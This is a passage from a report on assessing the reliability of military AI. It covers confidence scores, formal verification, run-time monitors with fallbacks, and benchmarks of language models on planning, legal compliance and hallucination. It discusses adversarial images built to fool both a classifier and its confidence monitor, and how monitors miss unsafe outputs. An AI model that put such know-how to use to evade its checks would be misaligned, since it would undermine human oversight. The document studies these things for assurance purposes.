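Another gap in the proof is the assumption that changing a pixel changes only that pixel's own attribution. In the two-pixel network above, changing either pixel alters both attributions. The theorem gives sensitivities of 4 and 2.5, when the true ones are 8 and 5. Both values are too low by the same factor, so the sampling probabilities are unaffected, but in a larger network the factors could differ.

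The reviewer added that the method does not need the theorem, since people will accept that changing unimportant features rarely changes the label. This seems right, because ABC sets pixels all the way to black, and the average effect along that path may be a better guide than the sensitivity at the original image. Without the theorem, though, the case for ABC depends on its experiments.

The all-black baseline also drew criticism, because integrated gradients gives no attribution to a pixel that equals its baseline value. In an image of a black truck on snow, the truck's pixels would get little or no attribution, and blacking them out would change nothing. The reviewer suggested DeepSHAP, an attribution method that averages over several baselines. The researchers tried it on the clothes and letters and found it slightly better than integrated gradients, which did better than plain slopes.

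Another reviewer doubted that attributions on ordinary photographs are concentrated enough to make the sampling efficient. The researchers responded with a plot showing that, on ImageNet, a small share of pixels has most of the attribution. SRI's summary, *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Network* (Jha, 2019), refers to concentration "observed in robust models", so the sampling may work less well on other networks.

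The comparison with Platt scaling, a relative of temperature scaling, matters most to a prospective user. The researchers added it at the reviewers' request, again as a plot. The marginal reviewer thought Platt scaling also gave lower scores to out-of-distribution images and found it unclear whether ABC did better. The researchers mainly argued that ABC needs no held-out data, but the reviewer replied that developers nearly always have some, because they use it to decide when to stop training. A military customer might not have any, so the argument is stronger for defence than for most commercial work. The reviewer also suggested combining the two scores, which might beat either alone.

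The same reviewer had asked for standard measures, such as AUROC or the gain in accuracy from withholding low-scoring labels. The researchers replied with a plot of accuracy against the threshold for rotated digits on background pictures. The plot does not show how many labels each threshold would withhold, so a customer could not use it to estimate how much work the withheld labels would add for a crew.

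The most serious objection for military use was that an attacker who knows about ABC can design an image that misleads the network and still gets a high confidence score. Researchers had already shown that tiny changes to an image can alter its attributions without changing its label. Jha and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that misleading both the network and its confidence measure is harder than misleading the network alone. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much harder it is. Their experiments used attacks designed only to change the label, and GARD's experience with other defences suggests that testing against such attacks is not enough.

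The NeurIPS meta-review recommended acceptance and asked for the Platt comparison, a clarification about concentrated attributions and a more detailed analysis of errors.

### Agreement is not a probability of being right

An ABC score of 0.90 means that 90% of the altered copies kept their label, not that 90% of labels with that score are right. A network that called every image "truck" would always score 1.0, even when the label was wrong. A network might also recognise an armoured vehicle correctly from its gun barrel alone and get a low score because hiding the barrel changes the label.

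The published results suggest that the scores are too low for digits and too high for letters. Of the ordinary digits, 30% scored 0.85 or less. If the scores were calibrated, the network would mislabel at least 15% of those, or at least 4.5% of all the digits. Ordinary MNIST classifiers usually make fewer errors than that, as did the one in Dong and colleagues' study, so ABC probably understates how often the network is right about digits. About a quarter of the letters scored above 0.85, even though no digit label can be right for a letter.

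Developers could correct this by measuring accuracy at each ABC score on labelled images, but ABC was meant to make such images unnecessary. Choosing a threshold raises the same problem, because developers need labelled examples to measure how many errors a given threshold lets through.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a British study for Dstl, was more favourable on this point. It reviewed ABC as one possible source of evidence for an assurance case, and said that ABC treats the network as a black box, so that its values "correspond to probabilities" and are comparable between models. But each value is the probability that a randomly altered copy of an input keeps its label. Each network's own attributions determine which copies it is tested on, so two networks with the same score may have passed tests of different difficulty. Integrated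 gradients also needs access to the network's internal gradients, so ABC does not treat the network entirely as a black box.

They also list as an advantage that ABC needs no new testing or calibration after retraining. That is true of calculating the score, but deciding how to use it can still require such work. Elsewhere, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that, when scores are not precisely calibrated, a contract cannot simply specify a threshold, and developers have to find a suitable one each time they retrain the model. They suggest instead setting limits on the percentage of all inputs that get a wrong label scoring above the threshold and the percentage that get a right label scoring above it. If 600 of 1,000 images score above the threshold and 12 of those are labelled wrongly, these figures are 1.2% and 58.8%. With other confidence measures, some classifiers of German traffic signs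 kept the first figure below 0.1% and the second above 80%. The 2019 paper does not give these two figures for ABC.

Their doubts about unfamiliar inputs are well founded, because an out-of-distribution image may fall in a region where the network's label is wrong but stable, or may get the same label as the baseline. If a classifier calls both an all-black image and an unfamiliar object "truck", blacking out parts of the object will tend to leave the label unchanged and so give the mistake a high confidence score. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a system would probably need a separate check for unfamiliar surroundings in addition to ABC.

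### Follow-up work and Army use

Some of the same researchers soon applied ABC to faked video in *Detecting Deepfake Videos using Attribution-Based Confidence Metric* (Fernandes, Raj and colleagues, 2020). They trained a network to recognise people from genuine footage, then compared its ABC scores on genuine and fake faces. The genuine faces scored above 0.94, which they used as the threshold, and the fakes generally scored lower. The test was small, and one of the datasets was made from ten original videos and ten donor videos. The network had also been trained on 80% of the genuine faces, and the remaining 20% showed the same people. Genuine faces of people outside the training data might score low too. The change of threshold from 0.85 to 0.94 is a further sign that the same score can mean different things for different networks.

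Later researchers have mostly cited ABC as earlier work. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) cites it and uses attributions to look for networks in which someone has planted a hidden fault. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples, Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also lists it among its references.

In 2020, the Army planned to use the metric more widely. Brian Jalaian, a laboratory researcher on the project, said it would apply in command and control, precision fire and decision support systems, and that engineers could add it as an extra block to many of the Army's image-recognition algorithms. The Army also reported that researchers were working with its test and evaluation community on "containerized" algorithms (software packaged to run on different computers) to measure the confidence of various models.

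In August 2021, the Army publicised a different method for making neural networks more certain about objects and threats. Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* (2021) attributes it to the laboratory and university partners in the Internet of Battlefield Things research alliance, which had also supported ABC.

No public document appears to show that the Army adopted ABC in a fielded system or a formal test. The Army has not published results for it on military images either. The published experiments used digits, letters, clothes, faces and everyday photographs.

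## What can be proved before use, and what can a monitor catch during use?

Tests and confidence scores deal with one input at a time. Before a system enters service, engineers can use *formal verification* to prove mathematically how a network behaves on every input in a chosen region, including inputs nobody has tried. For behaviour they cannot prove, they can add a run-time monitor, a separate component that checks the network during use and can hand over to a simpler system.

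### A proof for a network with two nodes

A property to be verified consists of a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. The verifier is a program that either proves the property, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Take a network with one input, *x*, and two nodes. Both nodes use the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, known as ReLU:

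*y* = ReLU(1 − *x*) + 0.5 × ReLU(2*x* − 1)

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output *y* stays below 0.65 whenever the input *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6. Testing inputs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 gives outputs of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, but this doesn't prove the claim, because there are infinitely many untested values in between.

*Interval arithmetic* works out the lowest and highest value of each term and adds them up:

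| Range of *x* | ReLU(1 − *x*) | 0.5 × ReLU(2*x* − 1) | Bounds on *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.6 |

The upper bound over the whole range is 0.7, so the proof fails even though the property is true, since *y* stays between 0.5 and 0.6. The bound is too high because it adds the largest values of the two terms, which occur at opposite ends of the range. Splitting the range at 0.5 lowers the upper bound to 0.6 in each half, which proves that *y* is below 0.65 everywhere.

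If the engineer had asked for *y* to stay below 0.55, no amount of splitting would have proved this, because *y* is 0.58 when *x* is 0.42, for example. The verifier could report that input as a counterexample.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the second term is never above the straight line 0.5*x* − 0.2. So *y* is at most 1 − *x* + 0.5*x* − 0.2, or 0.8 − 0.5*x*. This bound is largest at *x* = 0.4, where it equals 0.6. The best current verifiers calculate straight-line bounds like this throughout a network and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose.

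Splitting makes large networks hard to verify. The verifier may have to consider both cases when a node's sum could be positive or negative, and each such node can double the work. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Collision avoidance as a test case

The standard early example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had an advice table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for certified avionics, so they explored replacing it with 45 neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 nodes and receives the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and both speeds. It scores five options: no action, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

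Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote ten properties to check. One required the networks never to report "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Across 171 combinations of property and network, their tool produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and ran out of time on five. Proving one property for 41 networks took about 110 hours of computing.

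Thirty-five of the counterexamples concerned a single property about distant aircraft. The researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour in those cases was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The property was too strict for those cases. The remaining counterexample revealed a real inconsistency with the original table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

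Verifiers have since become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu cases within a limit of about two minutes per case, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, usually took less than three seconds per case, helped by a graphics processor.

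Even a complete set of these proofs would establish only what advice the networks give for stated inputs. To show that aircraft avoid each other, engineers would still have to establish that the sensors supply accurate inputs and that following the advice prevents a collision, which Katz and colleagues left for future work.

### How far verification scales

The Department of Defense says that formal methods, where they apply, give more confidence than testing can. Its 2025 guidebook cites a 2018 tool that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, but notes that such a network is still orders of magnitude smaller than a large language model.

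That example is now dated. In 2026, competitors verified properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, however, because some of those properties let only one pixel change. These were the winning tool's results on a selection of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
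| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The percentages are not comparable between rows. For TinyImageNet and CIFAR-100, the benchmark organisers removed images that a basic method could verify, so the remaining cases are harder than average. Region size also affects how hard a proof is. On one ACAS Xu network, the original 2017 tool took six seconds to prove that the advice stayed the same in a small region around one input, and about four hours for a region ten times as wide in every direction.

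Interest in neural network verification is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year, and eleven entered in 2026.

A verifier is a program and can be wrong. The 2026 organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from the winner. They recorded none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding tool. On the vision transformers, a tool that finished tenth overall claimed proofs for all 200 cases, far more than the winner. The benchmark cannot show whether those claims are right, because its designers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require every tool to produce a proof that others can check, and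 a defence customer would have good reason to do the same.

Rounding also casts doubt on proofs, because most treat the network's calculations as exact, while computers round each result and different processors can round differently. The competition used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount, so two tools could give opposite answers to the same question and both be right. In 2026 it required the inputs to respect the limits exactly. Engineers can reduce the problem by proving a stricter bound than they need. If the requirement is 0.65, for example, a proven bound of 0.60 leaves room for rounding errors that a bound of 0.6499999 may not.

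### Why "a vehicle is present" is hard to state

The properties for ACAS Xu are easy to write because each input is a physical quantity. An engineer can describe "another aircraft directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles. The inputs to a drone's classifier are pixel values, and nobody can define a truck in terms of pixels. Delseny and colleagues therefore treat the difficulty of specifying a learned function as one of the main obstacles to certification, separate from the difficulty of verifying it.

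Verification researchers usually avoid this problem by starting from an image that a person has labelled. The competition's object detector takes images of 52 × 52 pixels. Its property holds if, for every permitted change to a given image, at least one box still identifies the same object with a score above a threshold. This requirement is useful but applies only near that image. As stated, it also allows the detector to report a second vehicle that isn't there.

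A more ambitious approach is to describe the scene and use another network to generate the image. In one benchmark, a generative network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The best tools settled 20 of the 21 cases, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12.

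This brings the property much closer to something a commander would care about. But the proof covers only images that the generative network can generate. If it never generates a vehicle under a camouflage net, the proof does not cover that case. A person also still has to judge whether the images resemble what a real camera would record.

### Why a proof about pixels is not a reliability figure

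Most proofs about image classifiers show that the label stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a fixed amount. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved this. Ladner and colleagues list these figures for networks that developers had trained specifically to make such proofs easier:

| Images | Largest change per pixel, as a share of the brightness range | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
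|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.1% | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 0.4% | 41.2% | 27.8% |

The 66.0% is a proportion of test images, so it depends on the operational profile as much as ordinary accuracy does. It also allows for the worst change within the limit, which ordinary camera noise may almost never produce. For both reasons, the first network will not necessarily be right 66% of the time in use.

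The proofs also don't cover the changes that matter most for a drone. A frame recorded a second later may show the same truck from a slightly different angle. Pixels along the truck's edges may switch from dark paint to bright sand, which is a change of far more than 0.8% of the brightness range, so no proof about the first frame applies to the second.

One competition benchmark covers camera movement, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winning tool proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties and found six counterexamples. Some of those may be images that no camera position would produce, because the benchmark lets each pixel vary separately between its lowest and highest value.

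A proof can still contribute to a reliability estimate. In the cell-based method that Dong and colleagues used, proving that the classifier gives the correct label throughout a cell would set that cell's error rate to zero. Someone would still have to estimate how often inputs fall in the cell and show that the label is correct. If proved cells accounted for 2% of expected inputs, the proofs alone would guarantee a reliability of only 2%.

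Networks that are easier to verify may also be less accurate. The CIFAR-10 network in the second row mislabels about 43% of ordinary test images, compared with 8.5% for the normally trained one in Dong and colleagues' study. A customer who asked only for the highest certified accuracy could get a network that does worse on almost every mission.

### A monitor, a switch and a fallback

Engineers can also accept that the network will sometimes be wrong and limit the consequences. *Run-time assurance* runs the network in parallel with a simpler component that performs less well on average but is more dependable. A monitor continually checks whether the network can be trusted, and a switch selects which component's output to use. On a ground robot, the simpler component might stop the robot or drive it along a pre-planned route at walking pace.

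According to the Department of Defense, the monitor may check whether the system is in a state that was rare in training, whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, and whether a tiny change to the input would change the output. The monitor may also use a confidence score, but then it has the same weaknesses as that score.

The easiest monitors to trust apply a simple rule without evaluating the network. Suppose a robot travelling at 10 metres per second must not cross a boundary. If it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop. If the monitor and switch take half a second to react, the robot covers another 5 metres, so the monitor has to trigger braking at least 15 metres from the boundary. This rule takes a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can review, test to full structural coverage and perhaps prove correct. Testers have to measure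 the delay, because a reaction time of one second would raise the distance to 20 metres.

Physical limits of this kind work much better for monitoring steering and flying than for monitoring recognition. No simple formula can detect that a classifier has mislabelled a car in smoke as an "armoured vehicle", so a classifier's monitor has to rely on indirect signs and will make mistakes.

### What missed detections and false alarms cost

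A monitor *misses* when it accepts an unsafe output, and raises a *false alarm* when it rejects a safe one. Let *e* be the share of the network's outputs that are unsafe, *m* the share of those that the monitor misses, *f* the share of safe outputs that it rejects, and *b* the probability that the fallback is itself unsafe. The share of unsafe actions is then

*em* + *b*[*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

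The expression in square brackets is the share of decisions handed to the fallback. The formula assumes that the fallback is equally dangerous whatever caused the alarm.

Suppose a robot's network makes 1,000 steering decisions, 50 of them unsafe. The fallback is to stop, which is unsafe 2% of the time, for instance because the robot blocks a road under fire. Three invented monitors would give these results:

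| Monitor | Unsafe outputs missed | Safe outputs rejected | Stops | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0 | 50 |
| Lenient | 60% | 2% | 39 | 31 |
| Moderate | 20% | 4% | 78 | 12 |
| Strict | 4% | 40% | 428 | 11 |

The strict monitor catches almost everything, but it stops the robot at more than 40% of its decisions and makes it only slightly safer than the moderate monitor does. If stopping were unsafe 5% of the time instead of 2%, the strict monitor would lead to about 23 unsafe actions and the moderate one to 14. Many operators would also switch off a monitor that interrupted them so often.

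Developers can usually move between these settings by changing a threshold. In its advice on choosing models, the Department of Defense warns that the setting that seems to balance the two types of error best may not be the best one for the mission. The choice depends on how much worse an accident is than a delay, and on how dangerous it is to stop.

Testers need unsafe outputs to measure how often a monitor misses them, but a reliable network rarely produces any. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 10% of unsafe outputs, they need 29 independent examples, all of which the monitor catches. If the network produces one unsafe output in every 1,000 decisions, collecting 29 would take about 29,000 decisions. Testers can create faults deliberately, but the monitor may recognise these more easily than faults that occur in use.

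Testers also can't multiply the network's failure rate by the monitor's to estimate how often both will fail. As with redundant programs, the two may fail together, for instance when smoke affects both.

The Department of Defense also tells testers to examine the whole arrangement. They must check that switching works in both directions, that the fallback can do the job in the situations where it takes over, and that the components do not interact harmfully. For example, a controller might switch back and forth several times a second near a threshold. If the fallback is a person, testers must consider attention, fatigue and response time. The extra components need power and cooling, which are scarce on a small drone.

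### Demonstrations on aircraft

DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme looked for ways to keep assuring physical systems with learned components while they are in use. It supported Jha and colleagues' confidence score and funded work by Collins Aerospace and others on a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The engineers surrounded the network with several different monitors and showed that the system could remain safe when the network was defective. This shows that the design can work against the defects they tried, but not how often the monitors would miss others.

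One verification benchmark in the 2026 competition covers aircraft taxiing. It combines a steering network with a generative network that generates the camera's view from the aircraft's position and heading. Nine tools solved all 60 cases, proving 59 and finding a counterexample for the other. As with the generated pictures of vehicles, these results depend on how well the generated views match real ones.

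The best-known flight tests of learned pilots used the X-62A, an F-16 modified by the US Air Force Test Pilot School to test new control software. Learned pilots began flying it in December 2022 under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Human pilots on board the X-62A could switch off the learned pilot, so they served as both monitor and fallback. DARPA said they never needed to switch it off during the dogfights.

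DARPA counted 21 test flights over that period. Even if none of them had required a takeover, the zero-failure calculation would support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that at least 87% of flights would not require one. That calculation also assumes that every flight tested the same system, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software along the way. The flights show that engineers can revise a learned pilot quickly and test it in a real fighter with people ready to intervene, but they do not establish how safe it would be without those people.

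### A system that predicts its own competency

A monitor that rejects one output at a time may act too late to change a plan. DARPA's Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme wanted systems that could tell an operator in advance how well they were likely to perform. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024), a paper on machine self-confidence, describes four measures that the programme asked its researchers to use:

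- *Coverage* is whether the system has identified everything that affects its competency.
- *Correctness* is whether it knows the effect of each of those influences.
- *Fidelity* is whether it predicts its level of competency accurately.
- *Reliability* is whether it maintains the level that it has stated.

These measures are needed because a machine's high opinion of its own competency is not evidence that the opinion is right.

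BAE Systems, a defence company, applied the idea to a simulated self-driving vehicle. *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a network that estimates the distance to obstacles so that the vehicle can avoid any within eight metres. The company generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

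A second model learned to group the conditions that affect performance. It also grouped the patterns of activity inside the network, which the researchers call strategies. Something may be wrong if the network, in darkness, switches to a strategy it has used only in sunshine. The system predicts the strategy and the likely accuracy from the current conditions, and can suggest an alternative if the network is likely to fail.

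Planer and Sierchio report coverage above 95%. The system predicted the network's strategy correctly in 90% of trials. This rose to 100% when it predicted only how likely each strategy was, which is a different and possibly easier task. Fidelity was 80% when the system summarised a few combinations of conditions and 99% when it used all the detail it had learned.

The fidelity figures are hard to interpret because the researchers don't explain how they turned the Brier score, for which lower is better, into a percentage. If they subtracted it from one, a system that always gave a 50% chance of success would score 75%, and 80% would be only five points higher. They also don't report the number of trials.

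The paper defines reliability as how often the network meets an operator's requirement, such as detecting 99% of obstacles in time to avoid them when it is sunny, but gives no result for it. The published figures suggest that the system could predict the network's behaviour in this simulation. They do not show how many collisions the system's warnings would have prevented, or whether the groups of conditions it learned would be useful on a real road.

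## Can generative models be given reliability figures?

Testers can count an image classifier's mistakes because each image has one right label from a short list. A *generative model* produces new material, such as text, images or plans, and a single request may have many acceptable answers. Armed forces already rely on such models. Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used Claude, a language model, through Palantir's Maven software to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran.

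### What changes when the output is text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a raw number for every possible next token, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The software usually draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A temperature setting, which works like the *T* in temperature scaling, controls how often the software draws an unlikely token. If it picks the most likely token 99% of the time, the chance of doing so for all 300 tokens of a short answer is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Two runs of the same prompt will therefore rarely produce the same text.

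Two answers can give the same advice in different words, so *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) compared the meaning of repeated answers. At the default temperature of 1.0, all five models varied far more than rephrasing could explain. GPT-4 varied the most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini the least. The models are now old, but the method still applies. It measures consistency rather than reliability, since two different plans can both be sound.

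Small changes to a prompt matter too. DARPA's *Creating the AIQ Test* (2024) warns that a slight rewording, or even a change in word order, can produce a completely different answer. Such changes will arise in normal use because two staff officers will word the same question differently, whereas an attacker has to search for the pixels that mislead an image classifier.

The same model may also be used to summarise reports and to draft orders. These tasks have different operational profiles and different kinds of failure, so an accuracy figure for one is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on the other.

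### A hundred questions in ten wordings

Suppose testers write 100 questions about vehicle maintenance, put each one in ten wordings, and mark the 1,000 answers. Here are some invented results:

| Number of questions | Right answers per question, out of ten |
|---|---|
| 60 | 10 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 |

The model gave 700 right answers out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 70%. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from 67% to 73%.

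But the answers are not independent. If the model has not learned a tyre pressure, rewording the question will not help. The testers should first calculate the accuracy for each question, which here is 100%, 50% or 0%. The standard deviation of these 100 values is 40 points, so the standard error of their average is 40 / √100, or 4 points. The interval then runs from 62% to 78%. For estimating accuracy on new questions, the 1,000 answers have an effective sample size of only about 131.

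Asking each question in 100 wordings would barely narrow the interval. Asking a thousand questions in one wording each would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points but would not show how much wording matters. Asking 500 questions in two wordings each would give a standard error of about 1.9 points, which may be a good compromise. The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one wording.

The test also gives more than one reliability figure. The model is right 70% of the time for a user who asks once. It answers 60% of questions correctly in every wording, and 80% correctly in at least one. A supplier could truthfully quote any of these figures, so the contract has to specify which one counts. It should also specify whose wordings the test uses, since researchers' tidy sentences may not resemble messages typed in a moving vehicle.

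*evalci* (2026) describes a software library that estimates the uncertainty in a model's accuracy by repeatedly drawing questions at random, keeping all the answers to each question together, and measuring how much the accuracy varies. The library addresses an error that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) had already quantified. It also corrects for comparing many models. Twenty equally good models make 190 pairs, and uncorrected tests at the 5% level would show a difference in about nine or ten of those pairs by chance.

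### Checking a hallucination rate

A model's invented statements are commonly called *hallucinations*. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or with the text it was given. By this definition, a false statement is not always a hallucination. If a regiment moved after the training data ended, a model that names its old base has not hallucinated, but its answer is wrong and would still mislead a commander.

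Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens for the claim that frontier models hallucinate on roughly 27 to 85% of short factual queries. The original results do not quite support this. The 13 models included small open ones, and the three commercial models dated from February to August 2024, so they were not frontier models when the article appeared in August 2026. The percentages also leave out questions that a model declined to answer. The last column below, calculated from the published figures, puts them back:

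| Model | Questions refused | Wrong, as a share of answers | Wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 57% | 27% | 12% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 83% | 48% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 14% | 85% | 73% |
| Mistral, 7B | 8% | 81% | 75% |

Each of the 13 models answered between 8% and 75% of the questions incorrectly. This range does not estimate error rates in ordinary use, because Bang and colleagues chose equal numbers of Wikipedia pages from each of ten levels of prominence, including very obscure pages.

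Newer models still make such errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test with 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases with web search and about 60% without it. GPT-5.2 Thinking hallucinated in 38.2% with web search. The questions differ too much from those in HalluLens to show whether models have improved, and developers have released newer models since.

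### Graders that make mistakes

Paying people to mark tens of thousands of answers is expensive, so another language model often marks them. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on automated evaluation, lists scale and consistency as the advantages. But a consistent grader can still be wrong. In HalluLens, the grading model was about 95.6% accurate at judging whether an answer was correct, and about 97% of the machine-written reference answers were right.

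Suppose a grader is 95.6% accurate on right and wrong answers alike, and the model it marks is 99% reliable. The grader will pass 0.99 × 0.956 + 0.01 × 0.044 of the answers, or about 94.7%. Testers can work backwards from 94.7% to 99%, but only if they know the grader's accuracy very precisely. If they underestimated that accuracy by one percentage point, they would calculate a reliability slightly above 100%, which is impossible. A grader like this can separate a good model from a poor one, but testers can't use it alone to demonstrate 99% reliability, however many answers it marks.

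### Language models on military tasks

A plan may have no reference answer. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on mission analysis, in which a military staff works out what its orders and intelligence require before anyone proposes a solution. Each of ten invented crises came with ten to twelve documents, some incomplete or contradictory. Experts wrote 1,257 pass/fail items for grading the resulting briefs. One item is whether a brief identifies the tension between protecting civilians now and preparing for a possible regime change later.

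Each item has a weight. Requirements count for 2, 5 or 9 points, and listed mistakes cost 5 or 9:

score = (points for requirements met − points for mistakes made) / (points for all requirements)

If a brief meets requirements worth 9 and 2 points, misses one worth 5, and contains a 5-point mistake, it scores (11 − 5) / 16, or 0.375.

Muse Spark 1.3 did best, with 62% of items right and a weighted score of 0.574. Grok 4.6 scored 0.540 and Claude Opus 5 0.514. GPT-6 Astra met fewer requirements than some other models but made the fewest listed mistakes, 3.1 per brief, of which 1.4 were critical. Models met 58% of the requirements whose answer was in a single document, 49% of those that combined facts from several documents, and 33% of those that needed a judgement not found in any document. At least 60% of the failures were outright omissions, which a reader may not notice because every sentence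 in the brief can be true.

Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off all five briefs on one crisis and four of five on another. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues recorded these as refusals and graded only the text written before the cut-off. This scoring is fair from the viewpoint of a staff that needed the briefs, but it measures the provider's policy as much as the model's skill. Without the nine affected briefs, the model scored 0.510, about the same as Claude Opus 5.

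The researchers ran every model at least three times per crisis and averaged the runs before comparing models. The more than 1,000 graded briefs cover only ten crises, so the 95% intervals extend about 0.08 on either side of each score. The order of neighbouring models in the ranking is therefore uncertain.

They also checked the grader, a version of GPT-5.6, against four qualified planners on 190 verdicts. Corrected for chance, its agreement with the planners' majority was 0.54, where 1 is perfect, and the planners' average agreement with one another was 0.43. So the grader did about as well as another planner would. But two people who each pass half the items and have an agreement score of 0.43 disagree on more than a quarter of them. A second grading model from another company produced nearly the same ranking, which supports the ranking more than it supports the 62% figure.

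The 62% figure is not a reliability either. Every brief lacked at least two-fifths of the required points, so every model's reliability would be zero if success meant a complete brief. If success meant a brief that a commander could use after corrections, reliability might be high, but nobody measured that. The benchmark includes no briefs written by people, so it does not show whether human staff would do better.

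*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models follow the law. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The compliance score is the share of legal constraints that a model's recommendation respects. The leading closed models mostly complied, but small models suited to battlefield computers gave recommendations that broke the law in nearly 70% of cases. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed the models' weights to four bits or removed information from the scenarios. Asking models to write out their reasoning reduced violations.

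The 70% figure comes from scenarios that Li and colleagues built around legal dilemmas, such as human shields, so it is not the rate in routine planning. Their compression result means a unit cannot assume that figures for the full model apply to a compressed copy on a laptop.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) measures the accuracy and refusals of 21 commercial models on 519 prompts drawn from the law of war, rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations, and reports critical gaps. (This benchmark is unrelated to the ARMOR defence against printed patches.) *SALUTE* (2026) covers eight tasks on doctrine and defence news, and a model with about eight billion weights, adapted to defence material, beat its unadapted versions on all of them. Adaptation therefore seems to help on such questions, but a multiple-choice test of doctrine gives little evidence about the quality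 of a plan.

### Does expressed confidence track correctness?

A language model can express doubt by refusing to answer or by stating a probability. Software can also use the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, but these describe particular words. The model divides probability between "The bridge can carry 40 tonnes" and "It carries 40 tonnes" even though they agree. Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and group the answers by meaning. If eight of ten answers give 40 tonnes, the score is 0.8. Like the Army laboratory's attribution-based score, this measures stability, so developers have to check it against known answers for each task.

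The refusals in HalluLens suggest that, for the older models it tested, willingness to answer was a poor sign of being right. If models refused exactly the questions they would get wrong, all their remaining answers would be right. The smallest Llama model refused 83% of the questions and still got nearly half of the rest wrong. GPT-4o hardly ever refused, and its answers were wrong about as often. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) sets out a more direct comparison, using the HalluLens tasks and a collection of texts in which people marked the unsupported words.

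A written brief may express confidence only through its phrasing, so a reader who sees a flat statement has no score to recalibrate. MA-Bench deducts points when a brief presents a moderately confident attribution as confirmed fact. Models made about 28% of the critical mistakes listed in the rubrics, which include this and other kinds of error.

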